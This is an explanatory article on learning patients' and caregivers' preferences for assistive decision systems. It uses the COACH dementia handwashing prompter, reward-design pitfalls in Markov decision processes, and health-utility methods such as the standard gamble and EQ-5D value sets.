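# Learning What Patients and Caregivers Prefer from Behaviour, Policy Comparisons and Critiques Instead of Asking for Utilities

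## What has to be learned, and from what evidence

Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what people want, precisely enough for a computer to choose on their behalf. Systems that assist or treat someone over time are a hard case because they make many small choices in a row, such as whether to remind a person now or wait, whether to raise a dose, and when to call a nurse, and each choice changes what can happen next. To choose well, such a system needs numbers for how much each outcome, delay and intrusion matters to the people affected, but most people cannot supply those numbers on request. Researchers therefore also try to infer them from what people do, which of several plans they prefer, and what they criticise. In *Utility Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides, Boutilier (2014) gives the example of a system that prompts people with Alzheimer's disease, for which the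 preferences of patients and caregivers came from "observation, policy critique".

### The decision model

Most work on the problem models it as a Markov decision process. One example is a system that prompts a person with dementia through washing their hands. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what happens next. For instance, the tap is running, the person's hands are soapy and the system has given two prompts. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as playing a prompt, waiting or calling the caregiver. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in every state the system may encounter.

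The *reward function* attaches a number, r(s, a), to taking action a in state s. A prompt might carry a small negative number and clean hands a large positive one. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write it this way:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

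Here π(s) is the action that the policy π picks in state s, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less; for a session of a few minutes, γ can be 1. The value is therefore the reward for this step plus the discounted average value of the next state. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

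Sometimes the system cannot observe the full state, since a camera cannot show, for example, whether the person has forgotten the next step. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy chooses actions based on a *belief*. The belief assigns a probability to each possible state, and the system updates these probabilities after every observation.

### Why data give the transitions and not the rewards

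A designer can estimate how often people turn on the tap after a prompt by counting. If they do so 150 times out of 200, the estimated probability is 0.75, and more sessions make the estimate more precise. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with enough data, an analyst can estimate transition probabilities without assuming a particular formula for them.

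The reward cannot be learned from recordings in the same way. A recording shows that a prompt played and that the person then picked up the soap, but not how much they minded the prompt or whether they would rather have had help from their daughter. The exceptions are tasks with a simple, public goal, such as chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Outside such cases, Regan and Boutilier call the "observability" of reward "a convenient fiction". They add that transition dynamics tend to be stable within an application, while rewards differ from one user to the next. That contrast is a little weaker in care, since people with dementia also differ in how they respond to a prompt. But a few weeks of logs will reveal how a patient responds, whereas a designer cannot learn what that patient prefers from other patients' logs.

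Asking people for their utilities is difficult because they may not be able to say how much each consideration matters to them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A driver weighs a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians, distance from the curb, and a mild dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. There can also be too many values to ask for. One small test problem of Regan and Boutilier's, which divides three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, so a complete reward function for it has 900 entries.

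### Immediate reward and long-run value

Even someone willing to fill in all the entries may give a state's value instead of its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, lists this first among its practical pitfalls, noting that a state with low immediate reward can still have high value if good outcomes follow from it. For example, nobody wants to stand at the sink with the tap running for its own sake, so the reward for that state is 0. But if the person goes on to finish four times in five, and finishing is worth 100, the state's value is 80. A caregiver asked how good it is when the person gets as far as the sink is likely to give an answer closer to 80 than to 0.

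There is direct evidence that even people with relevant training make this mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards) write reward functions for a toy problem. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

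Most participants, 83%, ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and turned the ranking into rewards. About 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant, who thought that quenched thirst was better than a full stomach, gave a reward of 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under that participant's rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. In total, 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. This was a single toy problem, and most of the participants were graduate students. Still, they knew the definition of value and had an hour to experiment, so a caregiver who is new to the distinction between reward and value seems unlikely to do better.

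A small error in a reward can cause a disproportionately large loss in performance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0 and leads, after a long wait, to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there the system can stay put or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state and another long wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal's reward is 1,000 and a full round takes about 100 steps, so going round averages roughly 10 a step. Suppose also that somebody assigns the stepping stone a reward of 50 because they know it leads to the goal. Staying there for ever then appears to yield 50 a step, more than any other policy, but it actually yields −1 a step, the worst result possible in the example.

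Marklund and colleagues attribute the damage to the system being unable to visit the really good state often but able to linger in the stepping stone to it. Handwashing meets both conditions, because the session ends once the hands are clean, while a person can stand at a sink for a long time. An assistant built on the caregiver's score of 80 might score best by keeping the person standing there.

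Choices have the same ambiguity as ratings. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI assistant watches Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant would help by finding her a healthier ice cream.

### Event counts and weights

Designers can avoid assessing hundreds of separate entries by attaching numbers to kinds of event. Let φ(s) be a list with one entry per kind of event, equal to 1 if the event occurs in state s and 0 if it does not, and let w be the matching list of weights. The reward in a state is then w · φ(s), which means: multiply each entry by its weight and add up. Abbeel and Ng derive the value of a whole policy from this in two steps:

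V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The first expression defines value as the sum of discounted rewards at times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, averaged over everything that might happen under the policy. The weights don't depend on the time or on what happens, so they can be taken outside the sum and the average. This leaves μ(π), a list of *event counts*, which are the average number of times each event occurs under the policy, with later occurrences discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these counts feature expectations. Rawat and Rust describe the most detailed version, the occupancy measure, which has a separate count for every pair of state and action.

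The event counts depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so a designer can calculate or simulate them without knowing anyone's preferences. Only the weights have to be learned from people, and there may be just a few of them.

This convenience depends on what decision analysts call additive independence, the assumption that the contributions of different events simply add up. Regan and Boutilier build their questioning methods on the same assumption in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*. It fails if the fifth prompt in a session is more annoying than the first, and the usual fix is to count "a prompt after the fourth" as a separate event. Three prompts in every session and six in every second session also give the same average event count, so an extra event is needed to represent a person's particular dread of six-prompt sessions. Small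 departures from additivity are tolerable, at least for Abbeel and Ng's learning method, where the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward.

### Four kinds of evidence, one kind of constraint

A policy's value is a weighted sum of counts, so a statement that one policy is better than another is a linear inequality in the weights. Regan and Boutilier represent the reward functions still thought possible as a region with flat sides, and each new piece of evidence can rule out part of it. In their approach, the evidence can be bounds that a user or an expert states, answers to questions, or observed behaviour.

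A cyclist with a route planner can illustrate all four kinds of evidence. Suppose she cares only about saving time and avoiding the hill on her way to work, with a penalty of m for each minute and k for climbing the hill. The planner does not have these weights.

She might *state a number*. If she tells the planner that avoiding the hill is worth at least ten extra minutes, then k ≥ 10m. Decision analysts ask about gambles to determine such numbers more exactly, and the answers are the same kind of evidence.

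The planner might *observe her behaviour*. She regularly takes the flat road, which is eight minutes longer, so k ≥ 8m, provided that she knows about the hilly road and chooses the route that suits her best. Her behaviour adds nothing here to what she has already stated, but behavioural data are plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

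She might *compare* two plans for the week, one with no climbs and 140 minutes of riding, the other with two climbs and 110 minutes. If she prefers the plan with the climbs, then 2k + 110m ≤ 140m, so k ≤ 15m. A choice from a longer menu gives more information. Boutilier notes that picking one option out of five gives four inequalities, one for each option passed over.

Or she might *criticise* a route after riding it, saying, "It wasn't worth going round by the canal just to miss the hill." The canal detour took twelve minutes, and her remark implies that going over the hill would have been better, so k ≤ 12m. Together with her stated number, that puts k between 10m and 12m. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a similar conversion for robots. When a person corrects a robot, the method records a preference for the corrected behaviour over the behaviour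 it replaced. It also compares the robot's actions just before the correction with one another, because the moment a person loses patience is informative too.

All these inequalities assume that what people do and say reflects their preferences exactly. But a tired cyclist may turn the wrong way, and a polite one may hold back her criticism. A *response model*, an assumption about how preferences lead to what people do and say, allows for this by making some weights less probable where an inequality would exclude them. The most common one is softmax choice, in which people pick better options more often but not always.

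### The running example

The following invented example uses round numbers and serves as a common case for different methods. A prompting assistant helps a person with dementia through a daily task. Each session ends with the person completing the task unaided (worth 100), the assistant handing over to a caregiver (worth h), or nobody completing the task (worth 0). Each prompt subtracts c from the session's value. The designers chose 100 and 0 to fix the scale, so the unknowns are h and c. Sessions are short enough to ignore discounting.

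The designers have simulated three candidate policies and know the event counts of each. "Prompt often" prompts at every hesitation. It gets the person to unaided completion in 80% of sessions, never hands over, and uses six prompts on average, so its value is 0.80 × 100 − 6c = 80 − 6c. "Wait first" leaves the person time to remember, which lowers unaided completion to 70% and the average number of prompts to three. "Hand over early" gives one prompt and calls the caregiver if it does not help, so the caregiver is called in half of all sessions.

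The last column of the table uses the person's true values, h = 60 and c = 4, which the designers do not know.

| Policy | Unaided completion | Handed over | No completion | Prompts | Value | Value at h = 60, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt often | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 6 | 80 − 6c | 56 |
| Wait first | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 3 | 70 − 3c | 58 |
| Hand over early | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 50 + 0.5h − c | 76 |

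## The handwashing assistant whose designers could not get the numbers

The prompting system in Boutilier's slides is COACH, short for Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home. A team in Toronto built it to guide people with moderate-to-severe dementia through washing their hands, since many of them need a caregiver to tell them each step. The first version followed hand-written rules. In a trial with ten people, the number of steps they completed without a caregiver's help rose by about 25%, but the rules could not adapt to the individual. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, which required a reward function.

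### The model

The task has six steps: turning on the water, wetting the hands, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. The order of some steps can vary, since a person may take soap before or after turning on the tap. The model's state includes where the hands are, whether the water is running, the last step completed and the furthest step reached. It also includes recent prompting, such as the number of prompts for the current step and the time since the last one. The person's general responsiveness, high or low, is a hidden variable that the system must estimate from the person's reactions.

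COACH has 20 possible actions. Eighteen are prompts, one for each of the six steps at three levels of detail. A general prompt might be "use the soap now", while a specific one might add the person's name or the colour and position of the bottle. The other two actions are doing nothing and calling the caregiver, which ends the session. In the model, the caregiver then gets the hands washed.

The hidden variable affects how long COACH waits. If COACH prompted the person to dry their hands two time steps ago and they have not responded, the policy repeats the prompt when they are probably responsive and waits when they probably are not. A simpler version of the model, which has no hidden variable and assumes perfect sensors, always repeats the prompt, at the risk of annoying a slow person. In simulated sessions with noisy sensors, the fuller model scored 100.1 on average and the simpler one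 95.6. But these scores came from the designers' reward function, so the comparison cannot show whether they gave annoyance the right weight.

The team began with estimates of the transition probabilities based on clinical experience, and could then use 21 hours of video showing 600 sessions in which human caregivers helped patients. They had nothing similar for the rewards.

### Six numbers set by hand

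| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing the whole task | +300 |
| Reaching a step for the first time | +3 |
| General prompt | −4 |
| Moderately detailed prompt | −5 |
| Specific prompt | −7 |
| Calling the caregiver (test version) | −1000 |

A fuller journal report by Boger, Hoey and colleagues (2006), *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes*, gives −3 for the general prompt and explains the designers' reasoning. Detailed prompts carry larger penalties because the designers wanted to preserve people's independence as much as possible. As a result, the policy usually starts with a gentle prompt and adds detail only if the person does not respond. The system receives the 3 points for each step only once, because otherwise it could gain points by guiding someone through the same step repeatedly.

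The designers planned to compare COACH with a human caregiver, so they set the reward for calling a caregiver at −1000 to ensure that the system never made a call. The number does not represent anyone's preference. A call would earn 300 for the finished task and lose 1,000, a net loss of 700, whereas doing nothing carries no penalty. Boger and colleagues point out that in ordinary use the penalty for a call should be smaller than the reward for completion, or the system will score higher by leaving the person stuck indefinitely.

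Dividing these rewards by three puts them on the scale of the running example, where unaided completion is worth 100. A prompt is then worth about −2 and handing over −233. If we ignore the small rewards for single steps, "Prompt often" is worth 68, "Wait first" 64 and "Hand over early" −69. An assistant with COACH's test rewards would therefore prompt often, even though this is worth 56 to the person in the example and handing over early would be worth 76.

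Even without the artificial penalty for calls, "Wait first" overtakes "Prompt often" once the penalty for a prompt exceeds 3.3, or 10 on COACH's scale. That is not far above the 7 that the designers assigned to a specific prompt, and they had no measurement that could rule out the higher value.

The designers had chosen their numbers by talking briefly with caregivers, drawing on experience from the earlier trials, and looking at the policies that different rewards produced. According to the journal report, they kept changing the rewards until simulated sessions looked right to them. In effect, they were already working backwards from a policy they judged good to a reward function.

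### Thirty caregivers judge the prompts

The team tested the policy on professional caregivers before trying it on patients. A researcher with long experience of people with dementia played the patient in 33 filmed sessions. In some, a professional caregiver with over 30 years' experience prompted him as she saw fit. In the others, she read the policy's prompts word for word from a monitor, so that the voice was the same in both. The policy came from the simpler model, and a researcher manually entered the position of the hands and the state of the tap.

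Thirty other professional caregivers then watched six of the films, three of each kind, without knowing that a computer had chosen any of the prompts. They rated the prompting on five criteria: whether it identified the right next step, its level of detail, the time allowed before a prompt, the number of repetitions, and overall effectiveness.

The human prompter scored significantly higher on all five criteria. Each evaluator rated both COACH and the human prompter on each criterion, which gives 150 pairs of ratings. Boger and colleagues first wrote that COACH had the higher rating in 28 pairs, but the journal report splits these into 11 higher ratings and 17 ties. For overall effectiveness, two evaluators rated COACH equal to the human prompter and none rated it higher.

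Still, none of the evaluators suspected that a computer was involved, and they liked how the system handled lapses. In one film, the man ignores a prompt to dry his hands and takes more soap, and the next prompt asks him to rinse. One evaluator liked that the caregiver "did not correct John". Films of an actor can show that professionals find a policy plausible, but they are weak evidence of how a patient would respond to it.

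### The proposal to use critiques

Boger and colleagues wanted a better basis for the rewards than their own judgement. They had found that caregivers struggle to say how much partial success is worth compared with complete success, or how heavily to penalize a prompt, but often "recognize a good policy when they see it". They proposed showing caregivers the policy that is optimal under the current rewards, collecting precise criticisms, and re-engineering the rewards until the optimal policy agrees with those criticisms. Boutilier calls this kind of approach "indirect assessment". The 2005 paper does not specify how to turn a criticism into new reward values. Later methods fill this gap by turning critiques into constraints on the reward function.

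Another difficulty arises earlier, because the optimal policy depends on the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, and caregivers comment on whatever they notice. The 30 evaluators' written remarks about the six films give an idea of the mixture to expect, and the journal report counts how many evaluators raised each theme. The last column below sorts the themes by what a designer would have to change.

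| Remark | Evaluators | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase the prompts better | 22 | Wording |
| Allow enough time for each step | 17 | Reward or model of the user |
| Have the water turned off before asking the person to dry their hands | 13 | Model of the user |
| Add visual cues | 13 | Wording and presentation |
| Tailor prompts to the person's abilities | 12 | Model of the user |
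| Be friendly, polite and encouraging | 11 | Wording |
| Have the water turned on before asking the person to use soap | 7 | Model of the user |
| Check the water temperature | 5 | Reward (an outcome it omits) |

Most of these remarks have no bearing on the reward. For example, changing the numbers in the reward function would not improve a badly phrased sentence. The evaluators made the two remarks about the tap because they saw running water as a natural cue for what to do next. Although the remarks sound like preferences, this reason is a claim about how people respond, and Boger and colleagues proposed to address it by changing the transition probabilities.

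The remark about temperature is the one most clearly about what matters, because COACH's rewards don't include scalding. Even so, the team preferred to suggest a temperature regulator on the tap, which would remove the danger without anyone having to assign a number to how bad scalding is.

It is harder to tell which part of the model a request for more time should change. In the running example, suppose the designers start with a prompt cost of 2, so that "Prompt often" wins 68 to 64, and a caregiver objects that it doesn't give the person enough time. The designers could raise the cost of a prompt to 4, after which "Wait first" wins 58 to 56. Or they could decide they had underestimated how many people manage on their own when left alone. If "Wait first" leads to completion in 75% of sessions instead of 70%, it wins 69 to 68 with the cost still at 2.

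Both changes satisfy the caregiver, but they make the assistant behave differently in other situations. If the model of the user was wrong and the designers instead raise the penalty for prompting, the assistant will hold back prompts from people who need them. Recordings could help by showing how often people finish a step after a longer wait. The designers could also ask the caregiver whether they objected to the early prompt because it was unpleasant or because it was unnecessary.

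### The trial with residents

The next version of COACH ran in a care home in Toronto in the summer of 2007. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that tracks the hands and towel with a ceiling camera and can play video demonstrations. It estimates the person's awareness of the task, responsiveness and general level of dementia. The rewards were also more elaborate than before. The penalty for a prompt was larger if the person was aware of what they were doing, and a second prompt in a row added a further penalty. The system could now call the caregiver, but the penalty for this was large if the person was aware or responsive.

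The abstract of that paper mentions ten weeks and seven people, but the body describes eight weeks and six people, as does the clinical report by Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*. Eight people had joined, but the researchers withdrew one for health reasons and another because of aggressive behaviour. The remaining six washed their hands once every weekday, in alternating two-week periods without and with COACH.

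Five of the six had moderate dementia. With COACH, they completed 4.9 of the five essential steps without human help, up from 4.4, and their interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session. When the researchers took COACH away after the first period of use, performance dropped, and it recovered when they brought COACH back.

The averages hide large differences between participants. Two people could wash their hands almost unaided from the start. One man's interactions fell from 4.1 per session to 1.3. One woman regularly left out the soap, ignored COACH's prompts to use it, and responded only when a human asked. The sixth participant, who had severe dementia, managed more steps herself but still needed about 15 interactions per session.

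It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the prompts. Mihailidis and colleagues counted 147 prompts in response to a mistake and 152 when the person had made none. Participants ignored 253 prompts and correctly completed a step in response to only 30. Yet their individual averages imply that they completed about 65 more steps independently with COACH than without it over the same number of sessions. The caregiver's changed role may explain part of the difference. Without COACH she helped whenever she thought it necessary, but with COACH she waited outside unless the system called her or she saw a risk to the person's wellbeing.

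Whether the extra independence justified 152 needless prompts depends on how much the residents minded them, which nobody had measured. The trial's own score doesn't show this either. Hoey and colleagues used a human rater's notes on each session to calculate that COACH had earned an average reward of 3.74, compared with 4.8 in simulation. They took the closeness of the two figures as a sign that the model was fairly accurate. That is reasonable evidence about the transition probabilities, but not about the rewards, because both figures use the same hand-set rewards and would look just as close if those were wrong.

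### What became of the critique plan

There seems to be no published record that the team fitted rewards to caregivers' critiques as planned. In 2005, Boger and colleagues wrote that they planned sessions with caregivers to refine the reward function. They did use some of the evaluators' suggestions in the next version, but to change the plan of steps. They also mentioned "a more realistic reward/cost function" without explaining where its numbers came from. After the trial, Hoey and colleagues wrote that they still specified the reward function "by hand", and that designers should carefully elicit it from carers and users.

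A year later, in *People, Sensors, Decisions*, Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis (2010) again said that rewards must come from end users, and called finding a suitable reward function "a very challenging problem". Boutilier's mention of observation and policy critique therefore best fits the informal method, in which the researchers watched earlier trials and judged the policies themselves.

The nearest thing to a formal critique in that paper concerns a different system, a robot that guides stroke patients through reaching exercises. Over two weeks, a therapist working with one patient accepted or overrode each of the robot's decisions. The therapist agreed with 94% of its choices of target distance and 90% of its choices of resistance, but only 43% of its decisions to stop for a rest. The therapist thought the robot stopped too often, and Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis suggest raising the penalty for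 stopping. As with the caregivers who wanted more time, there is another possible explanation. If the robot overestimated the patient's fatigue, it would stop too often even with the right penalty.

Later work on COACH went in other directions. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) generates a model from a psychological analysis of the task and uses it in handwashing runs in which a team member played the patient. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) addresses the emotional tone of prompts and tests it in simulation. Methods for asking about rewards have at least been tested on this kind of application. The experiments in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* include a decision model for cognitive assistance.

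Designers of dementia-care systems have meanwhile kept choosing the numbers themselves. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), a robot loses 5 points when the person it is helping is in a negative mood. The designers based that figure on their own view of how much each factor matters to the person.

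## Asking for utility numbers directly

COACH's designers found that caregivers could not say how heavily to penalise a prompt. Decision analysts have an established method for getting such numbers, which is to ask people what risk they would take to get a better outcome and derive the number from the size of that risk. People can often answer this question even when they cannot say how good an outcome is.

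### From preferences between gambles to a number

The method comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The theory assumes that a person's preferences between gambles follow four rules, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
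- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as having B for certain.
- *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% holds the same thing in both cases.

Continuity supplies the question. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer offers a choice between some outcome x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, and then

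u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Independence is why these are the right numbers for choosing between policies. It implies that an analyst can replace each outcome of a policy with the gamble that the person finds equally good, without making the policy better or worse. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the chance of the best one equals the policy's average utility. The person should want the policy for which that chance is highest.

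In the running example, the interviewer offers a choice between a certain handover to the caregiver and a gamble that ends in either unaided completion or no completion. The person is indifferent when the chance of unaided completion is 60%, so the handover's utility is h = 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 0 = 60. "Hand over early" ends half its sessions in unaided completion and half in a handover. Replacing the handover with its equivalent gamble gives a 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 80% chance of unaided completion, the same as "Prompt often". "Hand over early" is better because it uses one prompt instead of six. It also beats "Wait first", so the designers can choose it without knowing how much a prompt lowers utility.

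Few people can name their point of indifference exactly. An interviewer can instead fix p and ask a yes-or-no question. The answer gives a bound on the utility.

### Trading years and marking a line

Health researchers often avoid probabilities. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999. Time trade-off accounted for 40% of the measurements, rating scales for 31%, and the standard gamble, the only one of the three that uses probabilities, for 29%.

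In a *time trade-off*, the person compares ten years in some state of health, followed by death, with a shorter life of t years in full health. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes interviewers varying t until the person is indifferent and then calculating

u = t / 10

Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years with an illness gives the illness a utility of 0.7. This calculation values every year of illness equally, like a constant reward without discounting. If the person cares 5% less about each successive year, the same answer implies a utility of (1 − 0.95⁷) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 0.75. The method also assumes that the value of a health state doesn't depend on how long it lasts, which *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* calls the method's main drawback. People may get used to a disability, or find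 that a pain they could stand for a month is unbearable after a year.

A *rating scale* is simpler still. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, patients in Hungary placed states of health on a line from 0, "the worst health you can imagine", to 100, the best. The utility is the rating divided by 100, so a state rated 65 scores 0.65. If a utility of 0 is supposed to mean death, the analyst has to rescale the ratings. If a person puts death at 10, the same state scores (65 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.61.

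Ratings involve no risk or sacrifice, which is also their weakness. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, object that expected utility theory gives no reason to treat ratings as utilities. Ratings may put the outcomes in the right order but with the wrong distances between them. The person in the running example could consistently rate a handover at 40 and be indifferent between it and a 60% gamble.

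### Utilities over several attributes

The gamble for h concerned only how a session ends, but the number of prompts matters too. Three possible endings and zero to six prompts make 21 combinations, and each further attribute multiplies that total. Boutilier describes a two-stage procedure that avoids asking about every combination.

In the first stage, the interviewer uses local gambles, which vary one attribute at a time. The gamble above gives a handover a score of 0.6, on a scale from no completion (0) to unaided completion (1). The best number of prompts is zero, which scores 1, and the worst is six, which scores 0. If the person is indifferent between three prompts for certain and a coin toss between zero and six, three prompts score 0.5.

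The second stage finds how much each attribute's full range matters. The interviewer now asks about whole sessions, using a gamble between the best one (unaided completion, no prompts) and the worst one (no completion, six prompts). With the true values of the running example, the person finds unaided completion after six prompts as good as an 81% chance of the best session. No completion and no prompts is as good as a 19% chance. These answers are the scaling factors:

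u = 0.81 × (score for ending) + 0.19 × (score for prompts)

If unaided completion is worth 100, the six prompts together lower utility by 100 × 0.19 / 0.81, or about 23, which is roughly 4 per prompt.

Adding scores in this way is valid exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same chances on each attribute taken separately. Suppose one coin toss decides between the best session (unaided completion with no prompts) and the worst (no completion after six prompts), and another decides between unaided completion after six prompts and no completion with no prompts. Both tosses give an even chance of completion and an even chance of six prompts, so someone with additive utility is indifferent between them. Someone who minds six prompts more when they end in failure will prefer the second toss.

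Boutilier sketches why the condition is enough. Let x₁ and x₂ be any levels of two attributes, and r₁ and r₂ fixed reference levels. Indifference between the two coin tosses means that

½u(x₁, x₂) + ½u(r₁, r₂) = ½u(x₁, r₂) + ½u(r₁, x₂)

and therefore

u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + [u(r₁, x₂) − u(r₁, r₂)]

The first term on the right depends only on x₁ and the bracket only on x₂, so the utility is a sum of two separate scores. The interviewer can check this by adding the two scaling factors, which should sum to 1, as 0.81 and 0.19 do. The person who hates fruitless prompting would give answers that sum to more than 1.

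When the check fails, the analyst can score the interacting attributes together. In one of Boutilier's examples, a car buyer likes red two-door cars and blue four-door cars but not the reverse, so colour can't be scored on its own. Scoring attributes together makes the questions harder, because the interviewer has to ask about combinations and hold fixed any attribute that appears in more than one group.

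### How countries put numbers on health

Health services use additive utilities on a large scale. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels, giving 3,125 possible profiles from 11111 (no problems) to 55555. A *value set* converts each profile into a utility on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. It does this by subtracting an amount for each problem, depending on its level (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026). In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, for example, a person whose only problem is slight difficulty with mobility scores 0.963, and the worst profile scores −0.733.

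*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, published in May 2026 by a team led by Donna Rowen at the University of Sheffield, gives the newest British values. Interviewers asked 1,200 adults to value ten states each by time trade-off, covering 102 of the 3,125 profiles. The protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), explains how to value a state that seems worse than death. The person imagines ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and compares these 20 years with t healthy years. If the two seem equally good, then 10 + 10u = t, where u is the state's utility, so someone who finds six healthy years equally good gives the state a utility of −0.4.

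Interviewers then showed people the ranking their answers implied and asked which answers they would reconsider. The team excluded those answers and used a statistical model to estimate how much to subtract for each problem. The worst profile had an estimated value of −0.567.

The model assumes additive independence, so severe pain lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the person is also depressed. The team could not have tested this properly with the states chosen. Rowen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that interactions were needed, and that estimating all of them would take an unmanageable number of states.

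An earlier value set for England shows how much utilities depend on the interviews used to collect them. Critics objected that too many answers fell on convenient values such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and that some people valued worse states above better ones. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, declined to use it. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored the same 7,169 questionnaires with the old and new sets. The average for the whole population was almost identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the old, but among people who called their health very bad it was 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the old.

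NICE adopted the new UK values in August 2026, replacing a set from the 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports how the change would have affected 39 past decisions. The estimated cost of gaining one year of full health, or its equivalent, fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines but rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without extending life.

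A value set would not help COACH's designers much. The self-care question records whether people have trouble washing, but not whether they would rather have help from a recorded voice or from their daughter. The value set also gives the average view of the public, but the assistant needs to suit one person.

### How the answers go wrong

If people followed the four axioms and understood the questions, different kinds of gamble would yield the same utilities. Wakker and Deneffe tested this with 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. The first set of questions located survival times separated by equal steps in utility, using a method that does not depend on how people perceive probabilities. On average, these times were 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5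 years has a utility of 1, the times in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Twenty participants then valued their own three intermediate times by standard gamble. The table shows their average answers and those from a similar experiment about money.

| Utility from the first method | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
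| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

Fourteen of the 20 people gave a higher answer than predicted for all three survival times, and nobody gave a lower answer for all three. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people overweight certainty, so they demand very good odds before giving up a sure thing. They also suggest that having to answer with a probability makes people focus on the probabilities and worry more about the risk.

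An error of this size could change which policy the assistant follows. Suppose that, for another person, a handover has a true utility of 25 and a prompt lowers utility by 2. The best policy is then "Prompt often", with a value of 68, compared with 60.5 for "Hand over early". If this person overstated the utility of a handover as much as the participants overstated the lowest of the three survival times, the designers would record h = 53.5, calculate a value of about 75 for "Hand over early" and choose the wrong policy. Nobody has measured whether people exaggerate as much about handwashing as about survival, and the smaller errors for money suggest that the size of the error depends on the topic.

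Ratings tend to be lower than standard gamble answers. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients valued seven possible states of health and their own current health with both methods, and the average rating was lower for every state. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* reports the same pattern for the possible results of thyroid surgery, and suggests that gamble answers are higher because people dislike risk and overestimate small probabilities. Neither result shows that ratings are more accurate, since ratings have no fixed relation to utility.

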